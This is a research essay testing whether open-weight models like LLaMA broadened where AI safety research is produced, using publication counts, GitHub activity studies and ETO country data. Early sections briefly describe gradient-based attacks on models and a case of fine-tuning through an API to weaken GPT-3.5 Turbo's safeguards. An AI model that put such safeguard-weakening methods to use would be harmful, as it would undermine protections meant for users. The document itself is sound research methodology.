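# Whether open-weight models have widened the geographic base of AI safety research

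## What the claim says and how publication data can test it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that the model then uses to answer prompts. The companies behind the most capable models mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which receives prompts and returns replies. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run, inspect and alter the model on suitable hardware. An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

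AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, developed near the companies that build them. Its main hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which had frontier AI companies and dedicated safety organisations before open-weight models spread. Capable models that anyone can download should make it less important to be near these companies. A student in Nairobi, for example, can now study a model's internals without working at one of the companies or knowing someone who does. This is why people often say that open weights have widened the field's geographic base. Here, the geographic base means the set of places where people produce safety research, and its breadth is judged by how many places there are and how research output is divided among them.

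### What the weights allow

Interpretability is the branch of safety research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Interpretability researchers record the activations, look for patterns that track a concept or a decision, and overwrite some of the activations to see whether the model's answer changes. An ordinary API returns only the finished text and perhaps a few probabilities, so researchers can't use it to record activations.

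Robustness research asks whether a model keeps behaving safely under unusual or hostile inputs, or after someone has modified it. Much of this research uses gradients. Let *x* be the input and *L* a measure of how far the model's answer is from the one an attacker wants. The gradient of *L* with respect to *x* shows how a small change to each number in the input would affect *L*. The attacker changes the input slightly to lower *L*, computes the gradient again, and repeats until the model gives the desired answer. Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights; without them, the attacker has to guess at changes and test them by querying the model. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a team that used hostile images to control a model's output more than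 80% of the time.

Researchers can do some fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new data) without access to the model's weights. OpenAI sells fine-tuning through its API, but as of June 2025 a customer could upload at most 512 megabytes, choose among three training methods, adjust a handful of settings and watch three summary figures. OpenAI had halved the upload limit during Miller and colleagues' study. This access is enough for some safety questions. One team they discuss weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few hostile training examples sent through the API, and got the same result with an open model.

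Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a company can alter or withdraw the model behind an API without notice, whereas a downloaded file stays the same. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through its website could not establish which version they were using.

Miller and colleagues examined 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, in any field, that used open models in ways that needed the weights. Two-thirds fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. In 137 papers on closed models, they found almost nothing but prompting, and the only fine-tuning was in eight papers they had specifically searched for. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that an outside auditor with access to weights, activations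 and gradients can mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly than one who can only query it.

Only a few releases matter here. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, then released no other open-weight language model for almost six years. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, and Alibaba's first Qwen models followed in September. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released two gpt-oss models that August. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

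### The claim and its citations

Bengio and colleagues make the most careful version of the claim in the same review. They write that open release "broadens the pool of developers and researchers able to study the model". They add that this makes harmful flaws more likely, though not certain, to be found, and that people around the world with fewer resources can use such models for research.

The claim is worth testing in its stronger form, which is that people who did no safety research before, in places that had little of it, now produce some and would not have done so without open weights. Read strictly, the claim is only that more people can use a model once its weights are published, which is close to a truism.

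The two sources cited as evidence for the sentence are both arguments. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written in the aftermath of GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their framework includes the number of additional people who will work on a solution after a disclosure, but as a question to answer case by case. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, Cable and Black, who were officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reason from the history of open-source software, where public code let a worldwide community find and repair faults. Neither source counts AI researchers inside or outside the hubs.

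The two citations are also in tension. Cable and Black want the AI community to learn from software security, while Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed too freely from it and suspect that openness brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software. A software fault usually has a patch, but a weakness in a trained model may not. This doesn't make the claim false, but the claim still lacks data.

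Later work has not filled the gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says open weights allow more open research and testing, but it describes research on safety tools for these models as limited. Miller and colleagues did their study because hardly anyone had measured how open models help research, although people widely agreed that they do. The study shows what researchers do with the weights, but it cannot show that the weights drew anyone into the field because it does not compare the same places before and after a release.

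### The case that open weights mostly help insiders

Researchers need more than a model's weights. In an overview of the policy debate, CSET acknowledges that open weights lower the barrier to entry but warns that many people will still lack the resources, access and incentives to do much with them. It says computing power, data and talent are likely to be scarce, and that the open ecosystem is mainly in the United States and allied countries. Solaiman and colleagues base their framework on the gap between releasing a model and making it usable, since a large model can be free to download but too expensive to run.

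Access to mentors, grants and contacts is harder to measure than the price of hardware, and may matter more in a young field. A student in Nairobi who has downloaded a model still needs advice on which experiment is worth six months of work, and money to live on while doing it. If open weights are useful only with that kind of support, they help people who already have it the most. The typical beneficiary would be a doctoral student at Berkeley who doesn't work at an AI company but has an advisor, a computing budget and a reading group.

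Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts from the same unequal distribution of hardware but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that most countries cannot train a frontier model, so adapting a smaller model that someone else has trained is one of their few options. Both arguments can be right about different kinds of research. Most models in the CSET sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Miller and colleagues judge that a single graphics processor or a small cluster can probably run them. Many universities could carry out an interpretability project on a model of that size.

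The disagreement is therefore about which ingredient was missing outside the hubs. In discussing the misuse of research, Shevlane and Dafoe coined the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who gain most from a publication, those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it themselves. How many would-be safety researchers outside the Bay Area and London are in that zone?

### What each view predicts

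If access to models was the bottleneck, an open-weight release should bring entry, meaning safety research by people or institutions that had done none before. Much of that entry should come from outside the hubs, because people inside them had other ways to reach a model's internals, most obviously through their jobs. The outside share of papers should therefore rise. There should be little change before a capable release, then growth after the months it takes to run experiments and write them up. Interpretability research should respond more than work that needs only prompts.

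If mentors, money and hardware were the bottleneck, an open-weight release would still lead to more papers, but mostly from established groups and newcomers who work near them. The share of papers from other places would stay flat or fall. Growth in those places would follow local events, such as a new grant programme or the hiring of a professor who already knows the field.

Before looking at any data, the best guess is probably a mixed result. Dozens of new places might each produce a paper or two while the hubs double their output. The number of places would then rise, but the distribution of output among them would barely change. Whether the geographic base had "widened" would depend on which half of the definition one cared about.

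Output outside the hubs can grow without its share of the total growing. Suppose the hubs produce 80 safety papers in one year and everywhere else produces 20. Some years later, the hubs produce 160 and everywhere else produces 40. Output outside the hubs has doubled, but its share is still 20%. To reach 30% of the new total, researchers outside the hubs would have needed to produce 60 papers.

The increase from 20 to 40 papers must also be compared with the growth of all AI research in the same places. If AI research outside the hubs tripled over those years, safety's share of it fell even though the number of safety papers doubled. The total also doesn't show whether new institutions have entered the field. The 40 papers could come from the two universities that wrote the original 20, or from 25 institutions of which 20 are new, so the names of the institutions have to be checked.

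### One paper, two places

Most of the available data come from databases of publications, which locate a paper by its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on it. Suppose a researcher in Berkeley and a researcher in Nairobi write a paper together. Under full counting, the United States gets one paper and Kenya gets one paper. Under fractional counting, the two countries divide a single credit and get half each. (Some databases divide by author instead, so that three authors in Berkeley and one in Nairobi would give Kenya a quarter.)

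Full counting gives the number of papers with at least one author from a given country, such as Kenya, and is a reasonable measure of participation. It is a bad measure of shares, because the country totals add up to more than the number of papers. In the CSET sample, Miller and colleagues found authors from US organisations on 65% of papers and authors from China on 38%, which adds up to 103% before any other country is included. The 12% of papers with authors from both are counted twice.

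The choice between full and fractional counting matters most when collaboration is rising. Suppose that none of the 80 hub papers and 20 outside papers in the earlier example had authors in both groups. The next year, the total is still 100, but 20 of the 80 hub papers also have a co-author elsewhere. Full counting doubles the outside figure to 40, while fractional counting raises it to 30 and lowers the hub figure to 70, even though no additional papers were written. Neither method shows whether a co-author in Nairobi led the project or labelled the data.

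Country totals also hide spread within a country, because the research hubs are cities. A new group in Kansas, like one in Lisbon, is too far from the Bay Area to join its reading groups in person, yet the Kansas group's papers count as American. If open weights had spread safety research across the United States, that spread would appear in a table of countries as American dominance.

### A test of cause

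To show that open weights caused a change, as opposed to arriving at the same time as one, a study would have to separate safety research that needs weights from safety research that does not. Reading activations, computing gradients and custom fine-tuning need them. Testing a chatbot with prompts does not, and nor does most work on AI policy. The study would then count both kinds, inside and outside the hubs, before and after a major release. With invented numbers again:

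| Papers | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the hubs, weights needed | 10 | 40 | ×4 |
| Outside the hubs, weights not needed | 10 | 20 | ×2 |
| Hubs, weights needed | 40 | 100 | ×2.5 |
| Hubs, weights not needed | 40 | 80 | ×2 |

Outside the hubs, research that needs weights grew twice as fast as research that does not (4 ÷ 2). In the hubs, it grew 1.25 times as fast (2.5 ÷ 2). Dividing 2 by 1.25 gives 1.6, so weight-dependent research outside the hubs ended up 60% larger than if it had followed the pattern in the other three rows. Economists call this design a triple difference.

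Each comparison rules out a rival explanation. A worldwide surge of interest in AI safety would raise all four rows, while more government funding for universities outside the hubs would raise both of the outside rows. A fashion for interpretability would raise the weight-dependent rows both inside and outside the hubs. The comparisons therefore isolate growth specific to weight-dependent work outside the hubs. If the second row had also grown fourfold, the same calculation would give 0.8, and the explanation based on downloads would be wrong even though outside output had quadrupled.

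The design still has weak points. LLaMA's release in 2023 is the natural event to choose, but GPT-2 had been available for more than three years by then and researchers used it heavily, so the earlier period already had open models, though weaker ones. Researchers may also abandon prompting studies once they can access model internals, which would shrink the comparison row and inflate the estimate. The design couldn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of a free interpretability course that opened to students everywhere in the same year.

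Sorting the papers is also laborious. Many papers use open models only by prompting them, which a closed model would have allowed, so finding "Llama" in a title is weak evidence that the work needed open weights. Miller and colleagues read about 550 papers to find their 258, and many needed a second or third reader.

### People who move and papers without a place

An affiliation shows where an author worked when the paper came out, not where the author comes from or trained, and people in this field move. Suppose the student in Nairobi downloads a model, teaches herself interpretability, publishes one paper and wins a doctoral place at Berkeley. Her next five papers would count as American. Open weights would have brought in someone the field would otherwise have missed, as their advocates hope, but the publication data would show the hubs increasing their lead. Movement in the other direction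 also misleads. When a researcher leaves a London company for a post in Singapore, the data may show a new location even though the field has not gained a researcher.

Some authors have no institutional affiliation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, as "Independent", which a database cannot assign to a country. People with no employer in the field are especially likely to appear this way, and downloadable weights should matter most for them. Research posted on a blog may never enter a database. Language also affects which work is counted, and Miller and colleagues partly attribute the large American share of their sample to the predominance of English-language work in it.

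The gaps probably vary by place and year, which can distort shares in a way that uniform gaps would not. If a database lacks affiliations for 10% of the 80 hub papers and 40% of the 20 others, it will show 72 and 12, an outside share of 14%. If it later misses only 10% of each group, it will show 72 and 18, and the outside share will seem to have risen from 14% to 20% even though only the record-keeping changed.

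## The release of LLaMA in 2023 and the activity that followed

Papers take months to appear, so yearly counts can't isolate the effect of a single release. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records activity by the day. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used these records to study what language-model researchers did after Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the model's weights and code to researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil society, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

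Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, asked whether LLaMA had led researchers to do more research or had only replaced older open models in work they would have done anyway. He knew of no earlier study that had used causal inference to test whether open software stimulates research.

### How the comparison works

Habibi used Papers with Code, a catalogue that links machine-learning papers to their code, to find papers on language models. He treated everyone who had contributed to those papers' code as a language-model researcher. He compared them with contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the game engine Godot and the web framework Angular. After removing Meta employees, he had about 6,400 researchers and 4,800 other programmers.

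He then counted each person's weekly contributions over the 21 weeks around the release. A contribution on GitHub is usually a saved change to code, but reviewing code, reporting a fault and proposing a change also count.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the researchers average 10 contributions a week before the release and 16 after it, while the other programmers go from 10 to 12. The researchers' increase is 6, but 2 of that probably comes from something that affected all programmers, such as the return to work after the winter holidays. Subtracting it leaves 4. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023), which applies the method to question-and-answer websites for programmers, cites this subtraction as the method's advantage over a plain before-and-after comparison. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount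 without the release, which nobody can check directly.

Habibi compared each person's weekly contributions with their own average before the release. The outcome is (*c* − *m*) ÷ *m*, where *c* is the person's contributions in a given week and *m* is their weekly average before the release. Someone who averaged 4 contributions a week before the release and made 10 in a given week afterward scores 1.5, a rise of 150%.

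The main estimate for all researchers is 1.20. Relative to the comparison group, the average researcher's activity rose by 120% of its earlier level, so it more than doubled. The margin of error is wide, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 159%. These are Habibi's results from several versions of the analysis:

| Version of the analysis | All researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
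| Weekly data, main estimate | +120% | +135% | +89% |
| Weekly data, allowing for earlier trends | +134% | +145% | +113% |
| Weekly data, reweighted comparison group | +111% | +125% | +77% |
| Daily data, ending before GPT-4 | +34% | +31% | +40% |
| Daily data, ending before GPT-4, allowing for earlier trends | +62% | +59% | +75% |

Habibi sums up the results as a rise of 40 to 140%, although the lowest figure for all researchers is a little below 40%. He also tried two other ways of identifying language-model researchers. Searching titles and abstracts for "language model" gave a rise of 140%, and grouping papers automatically by topic gave 124%.

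Academia is ahead of industry in the main estimate, but the industry estimate is so imprecise that the gap could easily be chance, and industry is ahead in the daily data. If access was the bottleneck, academics should have gained more from LLaMA, because people in companies often had other models to work with. The best support for this idea is that public code changes rose mainly among academics, though people in companies may do more of their work in private.

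### An average of percentages

The 120% figure is an average of individual percentages, which can be very different from the change in the total. For example, if one researcher made a single contribution in the ten weeks before the release and one every week afterwards, their output rose by 900%. If a second researcher made 20 a week throughout, the average rise for the two would be 450%, but their combined output would have gone from 20.1 contributions a week to 21, an increase of about 4%.

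Habibi chose this measure because raw counts would let the most active users dominate the result. His results for raw counts look much more modest. The average researcher made 0.78 more contributions a week, and a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, gave a figure of 1.133. He doesn't explain how to read that number, but it makes most sense as a ratio, meaning about 13% more contributions in total. Researchers would then have started from about six contributions a week, which is believable for people who write code for a living. If 1.133 were instead on the logarithmic scale that these regressions use, contributions would have tripled from less than one a fortnight.

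Total activity probably rose by about 13%, and much of the 120% comes from people who had done little on GitHub before. A surge among these people might reveal more about who takes part in research than a surge among the busiest, but it is also less reliable evidence, because someone whose quiet weeks fell just before the release will show an enormous rise whether or not they used LLaMA. The comparison group contains such people too, but it may not fully correct for them, since researchers may well write code in bursts before a deadline, while contributors to large software projects work more steadily.

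### Did LLaMA cause the rise?

The researchers' activity was already growing faster than the comparison group's before the release. Habibi adjusted for this by letting each group follow its own straight-line trend, and by reweighting the comparison group so that its earlier path resembled the researchers' more closely. Neither adjustment changed the result much. However, a straight-line trend accounts only for growth at a constant pace, and interest in language models may have been accelerating.

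The researchers' activity fell sharply in the week of the release, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi thinks they spent the release week trying out the new model instead of working on their existing projects, and he left that week out of his estimates. This is plausible, but he has no data on what they were doing.

OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To exclude GPT-4's influence, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data ending just before that date. He dropped the first week after LLaMA's release, which left 11 days of activity, and the estimated rise fell to 34%. He had expected a smaller figure because the effect seemed to build over time.

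That pattern also fits a general boom in language-model research that began with ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, about three months before LLaMA. Such a boom would have affected people who write papers about language models, but mostly not people who maintain a game engine. Habibi had a good reason not to use other AI researchers as the comparison, since LLaMA could have changed their work too. He also points out that if LLaMA did raise activity in the group he chose, his estimate is too low. But because that group works outside AI, subtracting its change from the researchers' change would not remove a boom specific to AI, and the estimate would count that boom as an effect of LLaMA.

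The selection of the researcher group raises another problem. Habibi downloaded the list of papers in January 2024, and he mentions no rule that a paper had to predate LLaMA. Someone who published a first language-model paper in autumn 2023 could therefore count as a language-model researcher from the start. Writing the code for that paper would raise the person's activity after February, so the group may include people who were selected because they later became busy. The comparison group probably has a milder version of this problem, since many people who contributed to long-running software projects did so years earlier.

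The study also lacks data on who used LLaMA, so a researcher who spent the spring prompting ChatGPT contributes to the estimate in the same way as one who spent it studying LLaMA's internals. Habibi acknowledges this and says that he can't make strong causal claims. His aim was to show that an open release can stimulate research, and he treats GitHub contributions as a rough measure of research effort. His main argument for a causal reading is that the result is consistent across methods, time periods and definitions. However, every version compares language-model researchers with the same kind of programmers during the same few months, so if the ChatGPT boom biased one estimate, it probably biased them all.

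LLaMA probably had some effect, since many researchers later built on it. But early 2023 was a bad time to measure it, and the true figure could be far below 120%.

### More work is not the same as new people

Even if the causal reading is right and LLaMA doubled the activity of the average researcher in the sample, this would not show that new people entered the field. The outcome variable divides by a person's earlier activity, which therefore cannot be zero, so Habibi included only researchers with at least one contribution in the weeks before the release. A student in Nairobi who opened her first GitHub account in April 2023 to experiment with LLaMA would not be in the data, and the estimate would be the same however many students like her there were.

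The sample may include newcomers whom the results don't identify as such. For example, a web developer who first worked on language models after the release and published a paper by the end of the year could appear in the researcher group because of the late list of papers. The results would not distinguish this developer's entry into language-model research from an established researcher working longer hours.

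The sample also covers language-model research of every kind, and a change to an interpretability tool counts the same as a change to a shopping assistant. The estimate therefore cannot show whether safety researchers ignored LLaMA or adopted it faster than anyone else.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closer to safety research. They work at Martian, an AI company, and want regulators to make frontier developers release small open versions of their models. They call the LLaMA release a "natural experiment" and count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used models derived from it to develop interpretability tools, attacks or defences. This shows that safety researchers found LLaMA useful. But Upadhyay and colleagues have no comparison group, so they can't rule out that some of these studies might have gone ahead with an older open model such as GPT-2. They also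 don't say where the researchers were based or how many were new to the field.

### Effects by country

Habibi had much of the information he needed to study geography. He used GPT-3.5 to extract each person's country, employer and sector from their GitHub profile, where users often describe themselves in a few words. Of the more than 63,000 AI researchers he processed, he classed 53% as academics and 24% as working in industry, with the rest undisclosed. He split his results by sector but reported none by country, either in the paper and its appendix or in the corresponding chapter of his thesis, *Essays in Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

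Running the same analysis separately for people inside and outside the United States and Britain, where the main hubs are, would be a small extension. It would show whether activity increased more outside those two countries after LLaMA's release, though only among people who were already active. Missing profiles could distort the result, and so could migration, because a profile gives the location its owner last entered.

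No later study appears to have measured the effect of an open release by country. This is difficult partly because such a release reaches most of the world at once, leaving no obvious group of unaffected countries for comparison. ChatGPT's effects have been easier to study because Italy abruptly banned it for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to compare GitHub users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. It reports an 8.4% decline in skill acquisition, measured by developers' use of new programming languages. The same design would be hard to use for LLaMA, because a government that can order a company to block a website can't easily recall a file that people have already copied to their own computers.

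Another approach is to follow many countries over several years, as *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) does for academic publishing as a whole. It uses data on countries and fields from 2017 to 2025 to examine whether ChatGPT made publishing more democratic. It argues that AI tools make it easier to turn existing research capacity into publishable papers but do not directly redistribute data, funding, contacts or reputation. ChatGPT is a closed product and the argument mostly concerns help with writing, so the results don't carry over to open weights. But the reasoning resembles the argument that open weights mostly help people who already have support, which researchers could test with a similar dataset restricted to safety papers.

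The remaining evidence on open models and geography is descriptive. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) uses download records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but groups downloads by where each model's maker is based. The results therefore show which countries supply popular models, but not where the people who download them live.

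*Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built their own language models on Llama and its design. These laboratories fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" well, since they had the skill to build on a strong model before they had produced one themselves. LLaMA clearly reached capable people far from California, but these laboratories were using it to develop competing models, which is not safety research.

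## AI safety articles by country, 2019 to 2024

Safety research in China has also grown quickly. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET data project, counts AI safety articles by country in its Research Almanac, an online dashboard. Between 2019 and 2024, China's count rose by 365% and India's by 1,481%, compared with 66% for the United States. These increases would be strong evidence that open-weight models widened the field's geographic base if they came from people who took up interpretability and robustness research once they could download good models. Judging whether they did requires knowing what ETO counts as safety research and what else grew in the same countries.

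### How ETO finds and credits articles

ETO works from a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It counts an article as AI safety research if one automatic classifier labels it as AI research and a second labels it as safety research. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the database, staff developed the second classifier by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and the two verdicts matched 75% of the time.

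The staff then wrote 83 rules, most of which match particular words, patterns or dates, and trained a statistical model on the rules' combined verdicts. In a test against articles that people had marked by hand, 73% of those the model labelled as safety research were correct, and it found 80% of the safety research in the test. At those rates, about 15,000 of the roughly 56,000 articles in the 2019–2024 count are not safety research, and the model missed about 10,000 that are. The errors matter here only if they are more common in some countries than in others. For example, a rule that matched the word "robust" would inflate the count for any country whose authors often describe ordinary models as robust.

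ETO uses full counting, according to its *Documentation* for the Almanac, so an article with authors in India and the United States adds one to each country's total. Articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract are missing from the data. ETO says Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on Chinese-language publications, so China's total is too low. The effect on China's growth rate is harder to guess. If many Chinese researchers switched from Chinese-language journals to English-language ones during these years, the data would show growth in safety research even if they published no more of it than before.

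### The ten leading countries

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% |
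| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% |

Output of AI safety articles grew faster in all nine other countries than in the United States. The documentation gives no formula for growth, but ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes one of the Almanac's growth rates as an increase "since 2019", so the figures most likely compare 2024 with 2019. On that reading, China published 4.65 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, and the United States 1.66 times as many. The ratio of China's output to America's would then be about 2.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2019 (4.65 ÷ 1.66), and the ratio of India's output to America's about 9.5 times as high (15.81 ÷ 1.66).

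India's growth looks less dramatic in articles than in percentages. If each country's output had grown at a constant rate, India would have gone from about 65 articles in 2019 to a little over 1,000 in 2024, China from about 460 to 2,100, and the United States from about 1,500 to 2,500. Actual growth was surely less steady. Still, India probably added roughly as many articles as the United States, and China probably added more.

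The shares are less reliable than the growth rates because many articles have no recorded affiliation. ETO includes these articles in the world total but can't credit them to a country. The ten countries' totals add up to about 32,000, even with joint articles counted more than once, so at least 24,000 articles come from smaller producers or have no recorded country. Japan, in tenth place, has only 931 articles, and it would take another 26 countries with almost that many each to account for the remainder. A large number of articles therefore probably have no recorded country, and every share in the table is too low. India's growth rate would also be too high if the database recorded the affiliations of Indian colleges more completely in 2024 than in 2019.

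### Highly cited articles

The Almanac can also limit its tables to the most cited 10% of each year's articles. The shares in this version imply a total of about 5,500 articles, a tenth of the full count, as expected. The last column below shows the share of each country's safety articles that are highly cited. Singapore and South Korea are outside the top ten for all articles, so each has at most 931, and their rates are minimums.

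| Country | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited total | Share of the country's own articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,643 | 30% | 14% |
| China | 916 | 16% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 313 | 6% | 13% |
| Germany | 264 | 5% | 10% |
| Australia | 230 | 4% | 19% |
| Canada | 209 | 4% | 14% |
| Singapore | 165 | 3% | over 17% |
| India | 100 | 2% | 4% |
| Italy | 100 | 2% | 10% |
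| South Korea | 99 | 2% | over 10% |

A Chinese safety article is about as likely as an American one to be among the most cited, so China's growth can't be put down to papers that few people read. An Indian article is less than a third as likely to be in that group. India's articles are newer, but that doesn't explain the gap, because ETO compares each article only with others from the same year. However, citations measure attention, and a good paper from a little-known college may get little of it.

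Singapore, by contrast, has few articles, but a large proportion of them are heavily cited. Nanyang Technological University has an author on 75 of the 165 articles.

### A very broad category

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The category includes robustness and alignment with human values, as well as fairness, unwanted bias, explainability, user training, and AI systems that work alongside people. ETO usually excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most work on privacy, and public-policy research is less likely to qualify. ETO deliberately made the category broad to cover many people's idea of AI safety.

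Much of this work doesn't need another developer's weights. If a hospital in Chennai trained its own small model to spot tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and its researchers published a method for showing doctors which part of the image led to the diagnosis, the paper would probably count as AI safety under "explainability". The hospital would already have the weights because it made the model. A study of whether a bank's lending model treats women fairly would count too, and it wouldn't need another developer's weights either.

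In its data up to 2022, ETO found prominent, fast-growing groups of related safety papers on themes including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Other groups covered data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which are closer to robustness. The country totals aren't broken down by theme, so India's growth could be almost entirely in explainability or almost entirely in attacks on language models.

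The leading institutions suggest that the category differs a good deal from the field that grew up around the Bay Area and London. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles, with 646. Stanford and Berkeley together have at most 857, or 7% of the American total. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, although the tenth, Baidu, has only 76. The American article count is therefore a poor proxy for the hubs' output.

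The Almanac category closest to robustness alone is adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page counts 8,984 articles for China and 6,064 for the United States in 2019–2024. China's total is larger than its total for all of AI safety, so the classifiers for the two topics must use quite different boundaries. China's output in this category grew by 105% and America's fell by 9%.

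### Three editions that don't form a trend

Earlier editions of the same data gave the United States a much larger share. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40% for 2017–2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* at 30% for 2018–2023. With the latest figure at 21% for 2019–2024, the US share appears to have fallen by almost half in a few years.

The article counts rule this out. The first edition covered about 30,000 articles, of which 40%, or about 12,000, were American. The second covered about 45,000, of which 30%, or about 13,500, were American. The latest edition has 11,829 American articles. Its period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and since American output was growing, the American total should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. Most of these articles had already been published by the second edition, so the change must lie in how ETO found them or assigned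 them to countries.

In October 2025, ETO updated its data sources and the software that matches authors' affiliations to institutions, so years can be compared only within one edition. China's share was 12% in all three editions.

### Growth in all AI research

China and India were producing more AI research of every kind during these years. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) describes China as the dominant producer and reports that India has also risen substantially.

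The table uses ETO's figures for all AI research to adjust for this expansion. If a country's safety output grew 4.65-fold while its total AI output grew 2.19-fold, safety's share of its AI research grew 2.1-fold (4.65 ÷ 2.19). The table covers nine countries and omits Australia, which isn't among the ten largest producers of AI articles.

| Country | Growth in AI safety | Growth in all AI research | Change in safety's share |
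|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,481% | 212% | ×5.1 |
| China | 365% | 119% | ×2.1 |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | ×2.0 |
| France | 109% | 11% | ×1.9 |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | ×1.7 |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | ×1.7 |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | ×1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | ×1.5 |
| United States | 66% | 35% | ×1.2 |

China stands out much less when measured by safety's share of AI research, which roughly doubled there, as it did in Japan and France. China's safety output rose 2.8-fold relative to America's. The general growth of Chinese AI research accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the remaining factor of 1.7 is specific to safety. India's safety output rose 9.5-fold relative to America's, with a factor of 2.3 from general AI research growth and 4.1 specific to safety, so India remains an outlier even after adjusting for that growth.

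The United States and Britain, which have the main hubs, are at the bottom. This is consistent with a widening geographic base, but also with other countries catching up, because the United States had the most safety research relative to its size to begin with. Over the whole period, safety made up 4.5% of American AI articles, 1.5% of Chinese ones and 1.2% of Indian ones. A topic usually grows faster in a country where it is new than in one where it is already well established.

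### Did open weights cause the shift?

Safety research was growing worldwide well before LLaMA. ETO's first edition reported that it grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. GPT-2 was available for part of that time, but capable open-weight models were not. The next edition reported an especially big jump in 2023. LLaMA could explain that jump, but excitement about ChatGPT could explain it equally well.

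Growth rates that compare only 2019 with 2024 can't show when China or India began to gain on the United States. If China had already closed half the gap by 2022, LLaMA, released in 2023, could explain at most the other half. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* lists articles by country, field and year, and a similar series for AI safety would show how much of each country's gain came before LLaMA.

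If downloadable models were the main reason for China's gain in safety research, China should have gained less in fields where such models matter little, and most in research on language models. The last column below shows how much China's output rose relative to America's in each field, calculated from the growth rates in the ETO tables and announcement.

| Field | Growth, China | Growth, United States | China relative to United States |
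|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 119% | 35% | ×1.6 |
| Large language models | 691% | 288% | ×2.0 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 105% | −9% | ×2.3 |
| AI safety | 365% | 66% | ×2.8 |
| Autonomy | 268% | 28% | ×2.9 |

China's gains on the United States are close to the reverse of what we would expect if open-weight models had driven them. China gained as much in "autonomy" as it did in safety, though "autonomy" covers self-driving technology and groups of machines that work together, and most of that research probably did not depend on downloaded language models. It gained less in research on language models, which should have benefited most directly from LLaMA and its successors.

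This is a rough test, because China's large car industry could explain the figure for autonomy and a low starting point could explain the one for safety. Open weights may still have contributed to either country's growth, but a gain of this size is not unusual enough to require them as an explanation. If open weights had brought many new people into robustness research, adversarial machine learning should have grown faster than AI research as a whole, but it grew more slowly in both countries.

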